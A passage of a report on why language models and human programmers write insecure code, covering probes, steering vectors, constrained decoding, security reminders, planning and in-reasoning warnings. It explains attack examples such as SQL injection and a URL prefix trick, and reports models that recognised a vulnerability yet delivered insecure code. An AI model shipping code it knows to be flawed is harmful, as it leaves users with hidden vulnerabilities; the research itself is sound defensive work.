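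Tiredness has no equivalent in a language model. In an interview with The CyberWire, the researcher Anita D'Amico said that code is buggier when programmers submit it between midnight and 7 a.m. She was describing bugs in general, and people who submit code at those hours may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but an effect of tiredness is easy to believe. A model's parameters don't change with the time of day, and the network does its full calculation for every token. A prompt that demands the code in ten minutes might change the code, because its wording is part of the text that the model continues, but it doesn't give the model less time.

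### Secure defaults for code that models write

Safe libraries should protect a model's code as they protect a person's, because if every ordinary way to call a function is safe, it doesn't matter which one the model is most likely to write. The YAML tasks described earlier fit this well, since the models wrote the flaw in Python but not in JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default.

A model is more likely to make mistakes with a safe library that is unfamiliar. Its training text contains many joined SQL strings and probably few uses of `TrustedSqlString`, so its first attempt may fail to compile. A coding agent can read the error message and try again, which uses extra tokens. Someone who asked a chatbot for a single answer is left with code that doesn't run, which is a nuisance but much better than an unnoticed vulnerability.

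Memory-safe languages deal with the buffer overflow in a similar way. Kern explains that Java, Go and Rust check that an array position is valid before using it, and that C does not store the length that such a check would need. The check takes time, although often very little, and compilers can drop it where they can prove it unnecessary. When a check fails, the program must do something else, such as stop or return an error, so an attacker may be able to crash it but cannot write into adjacent memory. Google reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, while it was moving new code to safer languages. Ordinary Rust code has this protection even if the model that wrote it was never trained on anything about buffer overflows. The protection does not extend to SQL injection, because a Rust program can send a database a query built by joining strings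 as easily as a Python program can.

Constrained decoding is a default built into the writing process itself. At each step, the surrounding software works out which tokens the rules allow, removes the others and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If A is the set of allowed tokens, then

P′(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summed over all v in A

for every allowed token w, and P′(w) = 0 for the rest. Suppose that after `WHERE owner =` a model gives the quotation mark a probability of 0.6, the question mark 0.3 and everything else 0.1. A rule against the quotation mark raises the question mark to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The model didn't need to learn anything for this, and nobody had to remind it.

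A rule that blocks only vulnerable programs is hard to find. Banning every quotation mark would reject sound code such as `WHERE status = 'open'`, where the quotation marks are harmless because no visitor supplies the value. The rule can also lead the model to write the question mark but omit the step that passes the name separately, which makes the query fail.

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) identifies a deeper problem. When a model writes from left to right, the software has to apply the rule to an unfinished program. If the code so far takes a visitor's input without cleaning it, the cleaning may still come ten lines later, so the software can't yet determine whether the program is insecure. Livshits therefore places more hope in diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it, so that software can check all of it before it is final. Livshits says most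 security fixes are only a line or two long, which should make it practical to insert something like a bounds check automatically, but offers no measurements of how well this proposal works.

Prefix tuning is a gentler method than a hard rule because it only makes secure code more likely. Researchers train a set of extra values that influence everything the model writes afterwards. Livshits cites work in which this raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92% for CodeGen-2.7B, a small and now very old model. Later research found that it can also make programs less likely to work. If security and correctness were independent, a relative drop of more than 36% (1 − 59/92) in the share of working programs would leave users with fewer programs that were both secure and working, despite the 33-point gain in security.

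## Is the cause inside a language model like the human one?

The Bonn researchers could ask programmers why a defence was missing, but the answers were unreliable. With an open model, researchers can record the numbers it calculates while it writes vulnerable code, change some of them and run it again. If these experiments show that the model has the relevant knowledge at that moment but doesn't use it, its failure resembles human inattention, and what works for inattentive people may work for models. If the knowledge is missing, or something else determines what the model writes, the human results are a poor guide.

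### How to look inside a model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model from the CoV-Eval results, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer, as the security company Synacktiv explains, transforms it a little further. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one adds something to the list:

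aₗ = aₗ₋₁ + attention + feed-forward

Here aₗ is the list for one token after layer l. The attention part comes from components called heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part comes from a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored list u for every token w in its vocabulary:

score(w) = u(w) · a₃₂

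The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A higher score gives the token a higher probability.

The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer. For example, it replaces a₃₂ with a₂₀ to show which token the model would favour if it stopped at layer 20. In the bank query, the question mark, which is the safe choice, might rank first at layer 20 and the quotation mark at layer 32. That would suggest that the later layers had moved the model away from the safe choice. But readings from early layers are often nonsense, because training never required those layers to produce an answer.

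A linear probe looks for information that may not have reached the model's predictions at all. Researchers collect activations from code they have labelled secure or vulnerable, then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

w · a + b > 0

for as many of the vulnerable examples, and as few of the secure ones, as possible. If the rule also works on new code, the activations contain information about the flaw in a form that is easy to read out. This doesn't show that the model itself makes any use of it.

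To test for use, researchers have to change the activations. A steering vector is usually the average activation for secure examples minus the average for vulnerable ones:

v = mean(secure) − mean(vulnerable)

While the model writes, the software adds αv to a at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B complete a web page that records stock orders. The model joined the username into the SQL command when they subtracted the vector, but used question marks as placeholders and passed the values separately when they added it.

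### A signal that loses at the last layer

Sandoval traced security-related activations through the network. He reports that the early layers detect the risky code, but the signal goes unused through the middle layers and is outweighed at the final layer by the pressure to produce fluent output in the required format. He argues that because the failure occurs in one place, it can be repaired there. Adding a steering vector for each vulnerability class reduced insecure output by up to 74%, without retraining or harming general code quality.

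Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, calls this a deployment failure rather than a knowledge deficit, meaning that the model knows something but doesn't act on it. On a generous reading, the model is like the freelancer who stored passwords in plain text, then sent back sound bcrypt code four minutes after the client asked. The vector prompts the secure code, as the client's message did. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model must already have been able to write the defence.

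However, the likeness is limited. The Bonn students mostly left the passwords unprotected because nothing brought security to mind. In Sandoval's account, the security signal is present throughout, but the format demand outweighs it. That is closer to the case of the freelancer who knew Base64 was wrong but submitted it for lack of time, so it is a version of the third view. The obvious remedy would then be to relax the format demand, and a reminder might do little while that demand remained.

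### Other researchers find the signal elsewhere

If the failure is in the final layer, other researchers should find signs of it there. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same Python requests ten times each and paired secure answers with vulnerable ones. Their probes told the two apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but the best layer depended on the vulnerability class. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) studied ten ways to misuse cryptography. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) probed models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. The following table adds results from two studies mentioned earlier in this report for other reasons.

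| Study | Model | Where the signal is clearest | Where steering works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval | Not named in his article | Present from the early layers, idle until the last | Final layer |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 15, of three shown (5, 15 and 25) | Layers 13–15 |
| Yan and Yao | Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 9–11 for four classes, final layer for one | Selected heads across many layers |
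| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 14 | Layer 14, the only one tested |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder | Last layer | Last layer |
| Huang and colleagues | Seed-Coder 8B | Upper-middle layers, fading towards the last | No comparison of layers |
| Melo and colleagues | Eight models | Layers 3–23, breaking down at the last | Not tested |

Three groups examined Llama 3.1 8B, and all ended up working mostly with its middle layers. Wendlinger and colleagues found that adding their vector to early or late layers had almost no effect on which of two programs the model picked as secure. This is hard to reconcile with a signal that has no effect until the last layer. Sandoval could reply that a vector added to the middle layers is much stronger than the natural signal, and strong enough to persist despite competing signals in the last layer. He also grants that other unsafe behaviour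 may not be so neatly confined to one layer.

The last two rows of the table support his view more. Melo and colleagues found that the direction separating vulnerable code from its repair hardly changed between layers 3 and 23 but was entirely different at the final layer. Something does happen to security information there, but the final layer has to turn everything into a prediction of the next token, so information about the programming language or the function's purpose may fade there as well. To show that format demands suppress security in particular, researchers would need to find that the security signal survives when the same task has no format demands.

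### What a probe may be picking up

A probe that separated secure from vulnerable examples perfectly at the first layer would be weak evidence that the model recognises vulnerable code that early. Before the first layer, a token's list reflects only the token itself and perhaps its position. The first layer adds a single round of information from neighbouring tokens, which is enough to detect the word "insecure" but not to work out whether a visitor's input can reach a database query. Lu and colleagues report that Sandoval's steering vectors come from pairs of instructions, one for a secure implementation and one for an insecure one. If his probes used similar pairs, they could have succeeded on the wording of the prompts alone.

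A probe can also reach perfect accuracy simply because it has more weights than training examples. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so with 100 examples it can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Only its accuracy on new examples is informative, and a good check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and measure its accuracy too.

Yan and Yao avoided the wording problem because both programs in a pair answer the same prompt. But their probe reads the average activation over the whole finished answer, which contains obvious clues. One of their five classes is unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from stored data and runs whatever code an attacker has hidden there. The secure answers typically replace one risky function, such as the loader for Python's pickle format, with a safer one, so a probe could score well on this class by detecting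 the function's name.

Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are often "aware" of vulnerabilities as they generate them, but their example doesn't show whether the model detects a vulnerability before or after choosing the insecure code. They scored every token in two password functions against the security vector, and the function that used the outdated hash MD5 contained the lowest scores. The model calculates the activations for the token `md5` only after choosing that token, so the low score could mean that it detected a bad choice it had just made, as a programmer might notice a mistake on reading back a line. A signal at the previous token would be needed to show that the model detected the problem beforehand.

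Even a signal that appears in time may have no influence. For each class, Yan and Yao took the 256 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads from which a probe could best read whether the code was secure. They switched these heads off one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the secure program changed. A head's readability was almost uncorrelated with its influence (the correlation was at most 0.072 in either direction), and the most influential head for each class ranked 64th or lower for readability. Testing only the most readable heads makes a correlation harder to find, and switching off one head at a time misses heads that can compensate for one another. Still, the influential heads were scattered across the network, so the failure doesn't seem to be confined to a single layer.

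### Knowledge that the model can't put into words

Sandoval's argument starts from models that explain a flaw correctly when asked, but Yu and colleagues found almost the reverse. They asked models whether real functions had a particular vulnerability, and included a description of the vulnerability and four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, yet a probe on its activations was right 79% of the time. The model recognised only 1% of the functions vulnerable to SQL injection, a very well-known flaw.

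The human studies have no equivalent of this result, which is like a programmer failing an exam while a brain scan shows the right answer. The result suggests that the model has useful information that appears in neither its code nor its answers. It may also reflect the prompt, since the larger Qwen2.5-Coder 14B failed to give a usable answer about a quarter of the time. Either way, the model doesn't fit the description of one that can explain a rule and then breaks it.

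Melo and colleagues suggest why the information might be hard to use. In their pairs of C functions, the vulnerable version usually lies further along a common direction than the repaired version. But when they used a probe to score functions one at a time, its AUROC was only 0.648. This is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen secure one, and guessing gives 0.5.

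Both results can be true. Suppose one function scores 10 before its repair and 9 after, and another scores 4 before and 3 after. The vulnerable version scores higher in each pair, but any cut-off that catches both vulnerable versions also flags the repaired version that scores 9. The model can therefore distinguish the worse of two versions, which helps a reviewer who can see both, but when it writes a function for the first time, there is no repaired version to compare it with.

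This also changes how to interpret the clean separation that Wendlinger and colleagues found at layer 15, because they had the model compare a secure and an insecure program shown together and choose between them.

The probes did much better at telling vulnerability classes apart. When Melo and colleagues used them to sort vulnerable functions into one of two classes, the median AUROC was 0.877. Like Opus 4.8 in the earlier test on repaired functions, these models recognise the kind of code better than the flaw itself, so their knowledge is incomplete, which fits the second view. The result is limited because the functions were all in C, the models had at most 15 billion parameters, and a more elaborate way of reading the activations might find more. The common direction could also partly reflect what edited code looks like in general, whether or not the edit concerned security.

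### What a successful steering vector proves

"Up to 74%" describes the best case, and steering results vary enormously between classes. Yan and Yao tested vectors on new tasks, first with a security vector alone and then with a second vector added. They had made the second by comparing working programs with broken ones. These are the numbers of flawed programs Llama 3.1 8B wrote:

| Vulnerability class | No steering | Security vector | Both vectors |
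|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 33 of 51 | 10 of 51 | 0 of 51 |
| Cross-site scripting | 28 of 51 | 9 of 51 | 2 of 51 |
| Code injection | 26 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 19 of 51 |
| Missing certificate checks | 3 of 51 | 4 of 51 | 4 of 51 |
| Path traversal | 23 of 70 | 19 of 70 | 21 of 70 |

By the measure Sandoval uses, this method cuts flaws by "up to 100%", but it had almost no effect on path traversal, in which a visitor reaches files outside the intended folder. The figures are somewhat inflated because Yan and Yao chose the best settings for each class of flaw on the same tasks they used to test the method. When they chose settings on separate data and scored security and correctness together, the method still did better than no steering on four of the five classes.

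The last column shows a problem with inferring the cause of the flaws from what fixes them. The second vector came from contrasting working code with broken code, and all of that code was secure. It still removed the last ten deserialization flaws. Yan and Yao suggest that the vector happens to contain a small security component. Even so, it would be implausible to conclude that the model wrote those flaws because it was suppressing its knowledge of how to make programs work.

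A vector can change which tokens are likely regardless of why the wrong ones were likely before. For instance, a rule against quotation marks makes the question mark likelier even in a model that has learned nothing about SQL injection. A vector made from secure and insecure database queries may likewise supply much of the defence itself. Yan and Yao's results fit this suspicion, because the secure programs mostly shared one kind of fix in the two classes that responded best, but with only five classes this could be a coincidence.

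Lu and colleagues ran the experiment that best answers this objection. Their method, CrypSteer, uses a single vector for all ten kinds of cryptographic misuse, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of secure programs from 62.1% to 77.1%. They then rebuilt the vector ten times, each time leaving out every example of one kind of misuse and testing the vector on that kind. Llama still gained 13.2 points, compared with 15 from the original vector, and none of the five models' gains shrank by more than about two points.

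This is the closest anyone has come to delivering a bare security request inside a model. The vector contained no example of the repair, so the model had to supply the defence itself, and it often did. But I would not rely too heavily on this result.

Several of the ten kinds are closely related. Fixed keys, fixed salts and other fixed starting values should all be replaced with random values, so leaving out one kind still leaves others with the same fix. Lu and colleagues also used all ten kinds to choose the layer and the strength of the push.

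The same study tested Sandoval's way of making vectors, which raised Llama's share of secure programs only to 66.6%. This wasn't a fair replication, because Lu and colleagues merged his vectors for separate flaws into one and added it at layer 14, whereas Sandoval uses one vector per class of flaw, at the layer where he thinks the signal gets lost.

Steering helps only a little on a broader set of tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CWEval, the benchmark used in the October 2026 comparison of 32 models. Steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 13.6% to 16.8%, but more than half of the working programs written with steering were still vulnerable. If the model had all the knowledge it needed and the vector made it use that knowledge, the improvement should have been larger, although a better vector might do more.

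### Imitation of common code

There is a plainer explanation for the flaws, which is that models write insecure code because they learned from so much of it. Huang and colleagues start from this assumption, and the mathematics of training makes it plausible. Suppose that a share q of the training texts continue a certain line with a joined string, and the rest with a question mark. If the model gives the joined string probability p, its average penalty in training is

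−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. A perfect imitator therefore writes the flaw exactly as often as its teachers did. It can do worse than them, too. If q is 0.6 and the software always picks the likeliest token, the model writes the flaw every time.

A model that imitates its training text can also explain the flaw correctly, because a question about security calls for a different kind of text than a request for a web page. Under this explanation, nothing suppresses the model's knowledge of security when it writes the vulnerable code.

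*Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (2026) describes a method that looks for this kind of cause inside the network. It identifies stored knowledge that contributes to vulnerable code and intervenes when the model is about to use it. Sandoval instead looks for knowledge of secure coding that the model has but doesn't use. A steering vector that pushes from "vulnerable" towards "secure" would help with either problem, so its success doesn't show which one the model has.

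Yan and Yao's data collection is slight evidence that the model draws on a mixture of good and bad examples. They could build their pairs only because Llama, given the same prompt ten times, sometimes wrote the defence and sometimes didn't. The YAML results also fit this explanation, since the flaw varied with the customs of each programming language and its libraries while the models and the type of task stayed the same. To account for this, Sandoval would also have to explain why format pressure is stronger in Python.

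The two accounts may be more alike than their papers suggest. Sandoval says the model drops the security signal in favour of something that looks like correct code, and the model learned what correct code looks like from its training data. If "format pressure" means the pull of familiar code, Sandoval is describing cases where imitation of the training data overrides the security signal. If it means the demands in the prompt, such as a template or a code-only answer, the two accounts do differ.

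The closest human equivalent of imitation is habit, or copying the first example found in a search. But the Bonn students looked for security code to copy only when someone asked for it. A model has no separate search step because it has already learned from the examples, and the prompt determines which of them influence its output.

### Scale, retraining and reminders

If Sandoval is right, larger models should recognise more flaws without necessarily writing fewer, because extra knowledge doesn't remove the competition at the end. If models instead imitate their training data, larger ones should match it more closely, so their code should become safer only if the data or the later training does. Yu and colleagues found that probes became more accurate with model size, from 69% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to 82% for the 14-billion one. The share of secure code fell from 83.8%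 for the smallest model to 76.8% for the middle one, then rose to 87.8% for the largest. Higher probe accuracy didn't reliably come with safer code, which fits both accounts.

The newest flagship models write safer code, but their makers changed the data and training as well as the size, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that no model family had closed the gap between working code and secure code. None of these studies examined the internals of a model with more than 16 billion parameters, and models that small may have little security knowledge to leave unused.

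Retraining is a better way to tell the accounts apart. Under the imitation account, the obvious remedy is to train on more secure code, while Sandoval thinks that addresses the wrong problem. Yan and Yao trained Llama further on 5,000 secure, correct programs. Deserialization flaws fell from 33 to 12 of 51, but cross-site scripting flaws rose from 28 to 36, so good examples alone are evidently not enough.

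Methods that contrast good code with bad do better. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) reports that changes to a model derived from preference training, which teaches it to favour one version over another, work better than those derived from ordinary training on secure examples. Huang and colleagues' DeepGuard also trains on pairs of good and bad code, and uses several of the model's upper layers instead of only the last. It raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 69.6% to 80.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The gains were similar for two other models but less than two percentage points for a fourth.

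These gains are evidence against the strong claim that training is the wrong remedy. They don't show that the models lacked knowledge, because training can also teach a model to use knowledge it already has. DeepGuard relies on the layers before the last one, which even fits Sandoval's idea that useful information fades at the end of the network.

Both accounts predict that a reminder about security will help, but for different reasons. In Sandoval's account, the reminder should strengthen the security signal, and it should help less as the format gets stricter. If the model is instead imitating what people write, the word "secure" makes the prompt resemble texts by people who care about security. The reminder should then help with vulnerabilities that such people usually defend against, and do little for those that even they often overlook, such as log injection.

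Yan and Yao compared how a reminder and a security steering vector affect the same heads. The reminder, which listed the pitfalls of the relevant vulnerability class, changed the activations considerably, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the vector. Two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway in 128 dimensions, the size of one head's output, with a typical cosine of about 1/√128, or 0.09. So the reminder acted on the model in a different way from the vector, rather than as a weaker version of it.

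## Do reminders and written plans work for both?

When the Bonn researchers asked freelancers to store passwords securely, many more of them tried, but most of the attempts were poor. Researchers can make the same request of a language model by adding a sentence to its prompt, and can test the model on identical tasks with and without that sentence. The best recent experiments also test whether the program works, so they don't count secure but broken code as a success.

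### A general request

Zhao and colleagues added a typical reminder to their feature requests: "Make sure to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". It doesn't mention a specific flaw or defence, so it is similar to what the freelancers received.

On hard tasks, coding agents usually leave out security defences when nobody asks for them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding part of the project from scratch. The specifications never mention security, and hidden tests run each program and attack it. Six agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was also secure for only 25.1%. Asking for secure code could therefore improve the results on many tasks.

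On easier tasks, the benefit of asking for secure code depends on the size of the model. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the 119 short tasks of CWEval, first unchanged, then with a general request for secure code, and then with a short list of flaws that the task might lead to. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts both worked and was secure.

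| Model | No request | General request | List of likely flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44% | 57% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 49% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 53% | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 71% | 87% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61% | 79% | 82% |

The general request did nothing for the smallest model and added 16 to 18 points for the three largest. It had almost no effect on whether the programs worked.

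Xu and colleagues also used CyberNative, a set of prompts that invite insecure answers. Some require an unsafe function such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits. Without a request for safe code, four small open models wrote it 17.8% of the time and six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, 21.8%. With a request, the rates rose to 33.9% for the small models and 84.3% for the commercial ones. Since the two groups scored similarly without a request, the commercial models seem to have had far more knowledge that they weren't using.

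These figures probably overstate how much the request helps. A model that uses `strcpy` when told to may just be following instructions, and the request gives it a conflicting instruction. Xu and colleagues also used a small judge model for this test, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of generated Python programs. They didn't check whether the CyberNative programs worked.

Older models responded just as unevenly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* describes a 2025 test by Backslash Security. A general request for secure code raised GPT-4o's share of secure code from 10% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 60% to 100%. The Bonn groups were too small to show whether such a request also helps knowledgeable programmers more than others.

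### What a request leaves undone

*SecReason* looks most closely at models that write vulnerable code despite a request for secure code. It used tasks on which a model had written a flaw at least once in five unaided attempts. The researchers then told the model that its code would run in production under strict security requirements, and told it to reread its draft and fix any weaknesses. Across two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B, the number of programs that were both secure and working rose from 75 of 765 to 462.

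In another 187 runs, the program worked but was still insecure. The researchers read the model's written reasoning for each one. In 72%, the model had identified the potential vulnerability but delivered insecure code anyway. Sometimes it left out the defence on the grounds that the prompt hadn't asked for it or that another part of the system would handle the problem. In other runs it tried the right defence but implemented it incompletely. For example, it blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects, which can lead to the same addresses.

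Most of the Bonn students who left passwords unprotected also said that the task hadn't required security. Nobody had asked those students for it, whereas the models' prompt included strict security requirements. The incomplete defences are more like the freelancers' unsalted MD5, a real attempt by people who didn't know enough. The researchers don't report how many runs were refusals rather than failed attempts, so we can't separate unused knowledge from incomplete knowledge within the 72%. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what determined its code.

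### A plan before the code

Constant reminders might wear programmers out. Many already write a specification, which describes what the code should do, and the time spent on it might be enough to make them think about security. To test this, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 developers online for *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* and asked them to write code or pseudocode that stores a password. About half had to write a specification first, in any form they liked.

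On the Bonn group's seven-point scale, the 61 developers who had to write a specification averaged 1.03 and the other 77 averaged 0.47. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). More than half of the developers who had to write a specification still scored zero. Only two developers reached the six points that count as secure, and both were in the specification group.

It isn't clear that the planning itself helped. Of the 77 developers who didn't have to plan, 43 said they had planned anyway, yet they averaged only 0.53, against 0.38 for the 34 who hadn't. Some of the 43 may have said they planned when they hadn't. People told to write a specification may also infer that the task deserves care, which would make the instruction a weak form of request.

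The specification seems to have made people think about attackers. Asked afterwards which threats they had considered, 34% of those told to plan mentioned unauthorised access to the database, compared with 15% of those who made no plan. But many developers didn't know what to do about the threat. Of the 53 in the whole study who hashed the password, about half chose an unsuitable method. One software engineer with eight years of experience claimed to have built login systems "hundreds of times" but scored 3. Another developer stored the password in plain text but, when asked about threats, explained that the best practice is to store a salted hash.

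Researchers have given models a more pointed kind of planning. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, eight models had to list five vulnerabilities that a task was likely to produce and then write the code while avoiding them. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model the name of the right flaw and nothing else. These are the results for five of the models on SecCodePLT, a set of 1,071 Python tasks:

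| Model | Flawed programs, no list | Flawed, own list | Flawed, right name supplied | Own list included the right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8% | 9.6% | 7.7% | 18% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 48% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 6.0% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 71% |

GPT-4o usually listed the right flaw in advance, and on those tasks its rate of flawed code fell from 14.0% to 0.4%, as the first view predicts. The small models mostly failed to predict the flaw. CodeLlama 34B also hardly improved even when the right flaw was named.

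A wrong list can make code less secure. On another benchmark, SecurityEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo's list missed the relevant flaw for 70 tasks. The model wrote that flaw in three of those tasks without a list and in 16 with one. The researchers suggest that misleading guidance leads a model to make the wrong changes.

These figures come from the static analyser CodeQL, and the study didn't test whether the programs worked. When Xu and colleagues ran CodeQL on 800 CyberNative programs, half of them vulnerable, it classified about 50% of them correctly, no better than chance. Such errors would tend to hide real differences between conditions, so they are unlikely to explain GPT-4o's large improvement, but they make the small changes hard to trust.

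### Whose knowledge is in the plan?

Xu and colleagues argue that a model can write insecure code because it doesn't activate security knowledge it has. In their method, one model predicts the flaws that a task might lead to. The method then looks up the official description and recommended defences for each flaw and adds this information to the prompt of the model that writes the code.

Their best evidence comes from a version that left out the descriptions and defences. With only the names of up to three flaws, the four small models wrote safe code for 88.0% of the CyberNative tasks, almost as often as with the full text (91.2%). With full descriptions of randomly chosen flaws, they wrote safe code for only 44.2%. The names don't explain how to build a defence, so the small models must have known many of the defences already.

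However, they didn't necessarily know where those defences belonged. The largest model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, had written the list for all the others. When each model had to predict the flaws in the CWEval tasks itself, Gemma 4 31B had the right flaw among its first three guesses for 58% of the tasks, and Gemma 3 4B for 9%. A small model that receives the list is therefore like a junior programmer whose senior colleague has said which attack to worry about. Giving it the list is partly teaching, which fits the second view as well as the first.

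The CWEval results in the earlier table support this reading. Compared with a general request, the list added 8 to 13 points for the four smaller models but only 2 and 3 points for the two largest. The largest models could presumably identify more of the risks without the list, and they also had less room to improve.

For a strong current model, naming the flaw also seems to add a modest benefit. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that matches each task with entries from the CWE list. The system beat the coding agent Claude Code, which had a security-focused prompt, by a little over 6% on code that was both secure and working. In *SecureForge* (2026), automatically optimised prompts reduced weaknesses more than a security prompt that included information about the flaw being tested.

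Longer lists don't help either. In the CyberNative tests, the share of safe code peaked when the prompt described three to five flaws and then declined. When the prompt described 100 flaws, the share was below 40% for C++, probably because the relevant flaw was hard to pick out from the rest.

These results don't fairly compare planning by models and by people, though they make it look far more useful for models. Asking for a list of vulnerabilities is already a security request, whereas a specification describes what the code should do. There seems to be no experiment in which developers had to name five likely flaws before coding. It would be cheap to run, and the results for small models suggest checking whether the developers who benefit are the ones who name the right flaw.

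### A warning at the moment of the mistake

A general request comes before the code is written, so the programmer has to work out later which line it applies to. A warning can appear once the code exists and identify the line. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, built warnings into PyCrypto, a Python library for encryption. If a program used an insecure option, such as the outdated cipher RC4, the library printed a message in the developer's console. The message described the problem, gave the file and line, explained the danger and, where possible, included secure code to paste in.

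Gorski and colleagues tested the warning with 53 experienced Python developers. Of those who had written insecure code and saw the warning, 73% fixed their code. This is a much better result than with the specification, though the tasks were different and the warning practically contained the answer.

For the same reason, the result doesn't show that the developers already knew what to do. PyCrypto's manual described DES, another weak cipher, as secure, so it could have misled a developer who looked it up. Testing a version of the warning without the replacement code would have shown how many developers needed only a reminder. The warning's design also borrowed heavily from warnings for ordinary computer users. Gorski, Acar and colleagues later ran focus groups with 25 professional developers to find out what they wanted from such messages (*Listen to Developers!*, 2020).

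*SecReason* does something similar for models that reason in writing before they answer. These models usually draft the program during their reasoning and then copy it out. In five of the six models examined, more than 73% of the lines in the final program had already appeared in a draft.

A model can reason about security in general and still not correct a flaw in its draft. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for words such as "secure" and "vulnerability". When these words appeared, 5% to 61% of the working programs were still insecure, depending on the model and the benchmark. Insecure programs tended to come with fewer such mentions than secure ones, but the difference was often small.

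One example shows how a model can think of the right danger and still miss it. The task was to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. If the domain is `example.com`, these are a normal result and an attack:

```text
prefix shop       ->  https://shop.example.com
prefix evil.com#  ->  https://evil.com#.example.com
```

In a web address, whatever follows `#` is not part of the server's name, so the second address leads to `evil.com`. An attacker can use this to make the program send requests to a server of their choice. Early in its reasoning, Qwen wrote that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid. It then drafted a check that rejected only slashes and empty text, re-read the draft, and concluded that the check was sufficient. It never compared the check with its earlier note about `#` and `?`.

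The system makes that comparison outside the model, checking each statement against a set of security rules as soon as the model completes it. At the end of a function, it also traces where the user's input has gone. When a rule matches, the system interrupts the model and inserts a warning into its reasoning. The warning names the flaw, quotes the code and suggests a fix, much as PyCrypto's warning did. The model then continues from there.

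With these warnings, the share of programs that were both secure and working rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%, depending on the model and benchmark. The same experiment also tested a general request and a prompt that described the right flaw and its defences in advance, so the three kinds of help can be compared on the same tasks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and combine both models and both benchmarks.

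| Help given | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 (10%) | 649 (85%) | 41 (5%) |
| General request | 462 (60%) | 187 (24%) | 116 (15%) |
| Right flaw described in the prompt | 587 (77%) | 36 (5%) | 142 (19%) |
| Warning during the reasoning | 645 (84%) | 10 (1%) | 110 (14%) |

The first row makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because the researchers chose tasks the models had failed, and the models would have done better on some of them on a second try. The differences between the rows are still large. A general request produced most of the improvement over no help, and naming the flaw produced most of the rest. The timing of the warning mattered less. For Qwen, the difference between a description in advance and a warning during the reasoning was small enough to be due to chance, but for Gemma the warning during the reasoning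 was clearly better.

Without the suggested fix, the warning still named the flaw and quoted the code, but the share of secure and working programs fell from 81% to 60% for Qwen and from 88% to 62% for Gemma, about the same as with the general request. Like many of the freelancers, these models often had to be told what the defence was.

This seems to conflict with the finding that names alone are nearly enough. The most likely reason is that many CyberNative flaws can be fixed with a standard replacement, such as a copying function with a length limit, and the judge model didn't require the program to work. A check on web addresses has no such replacement.

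### Knowing which flaw to name

PyCrypto's warnings were reliable because RC4 is weak wherever it appears, so the library could detect the mistake from a single function call. Most flaws depend on context. For example, a joined string in a database query is dangerous only if a visitor supplied part of it.

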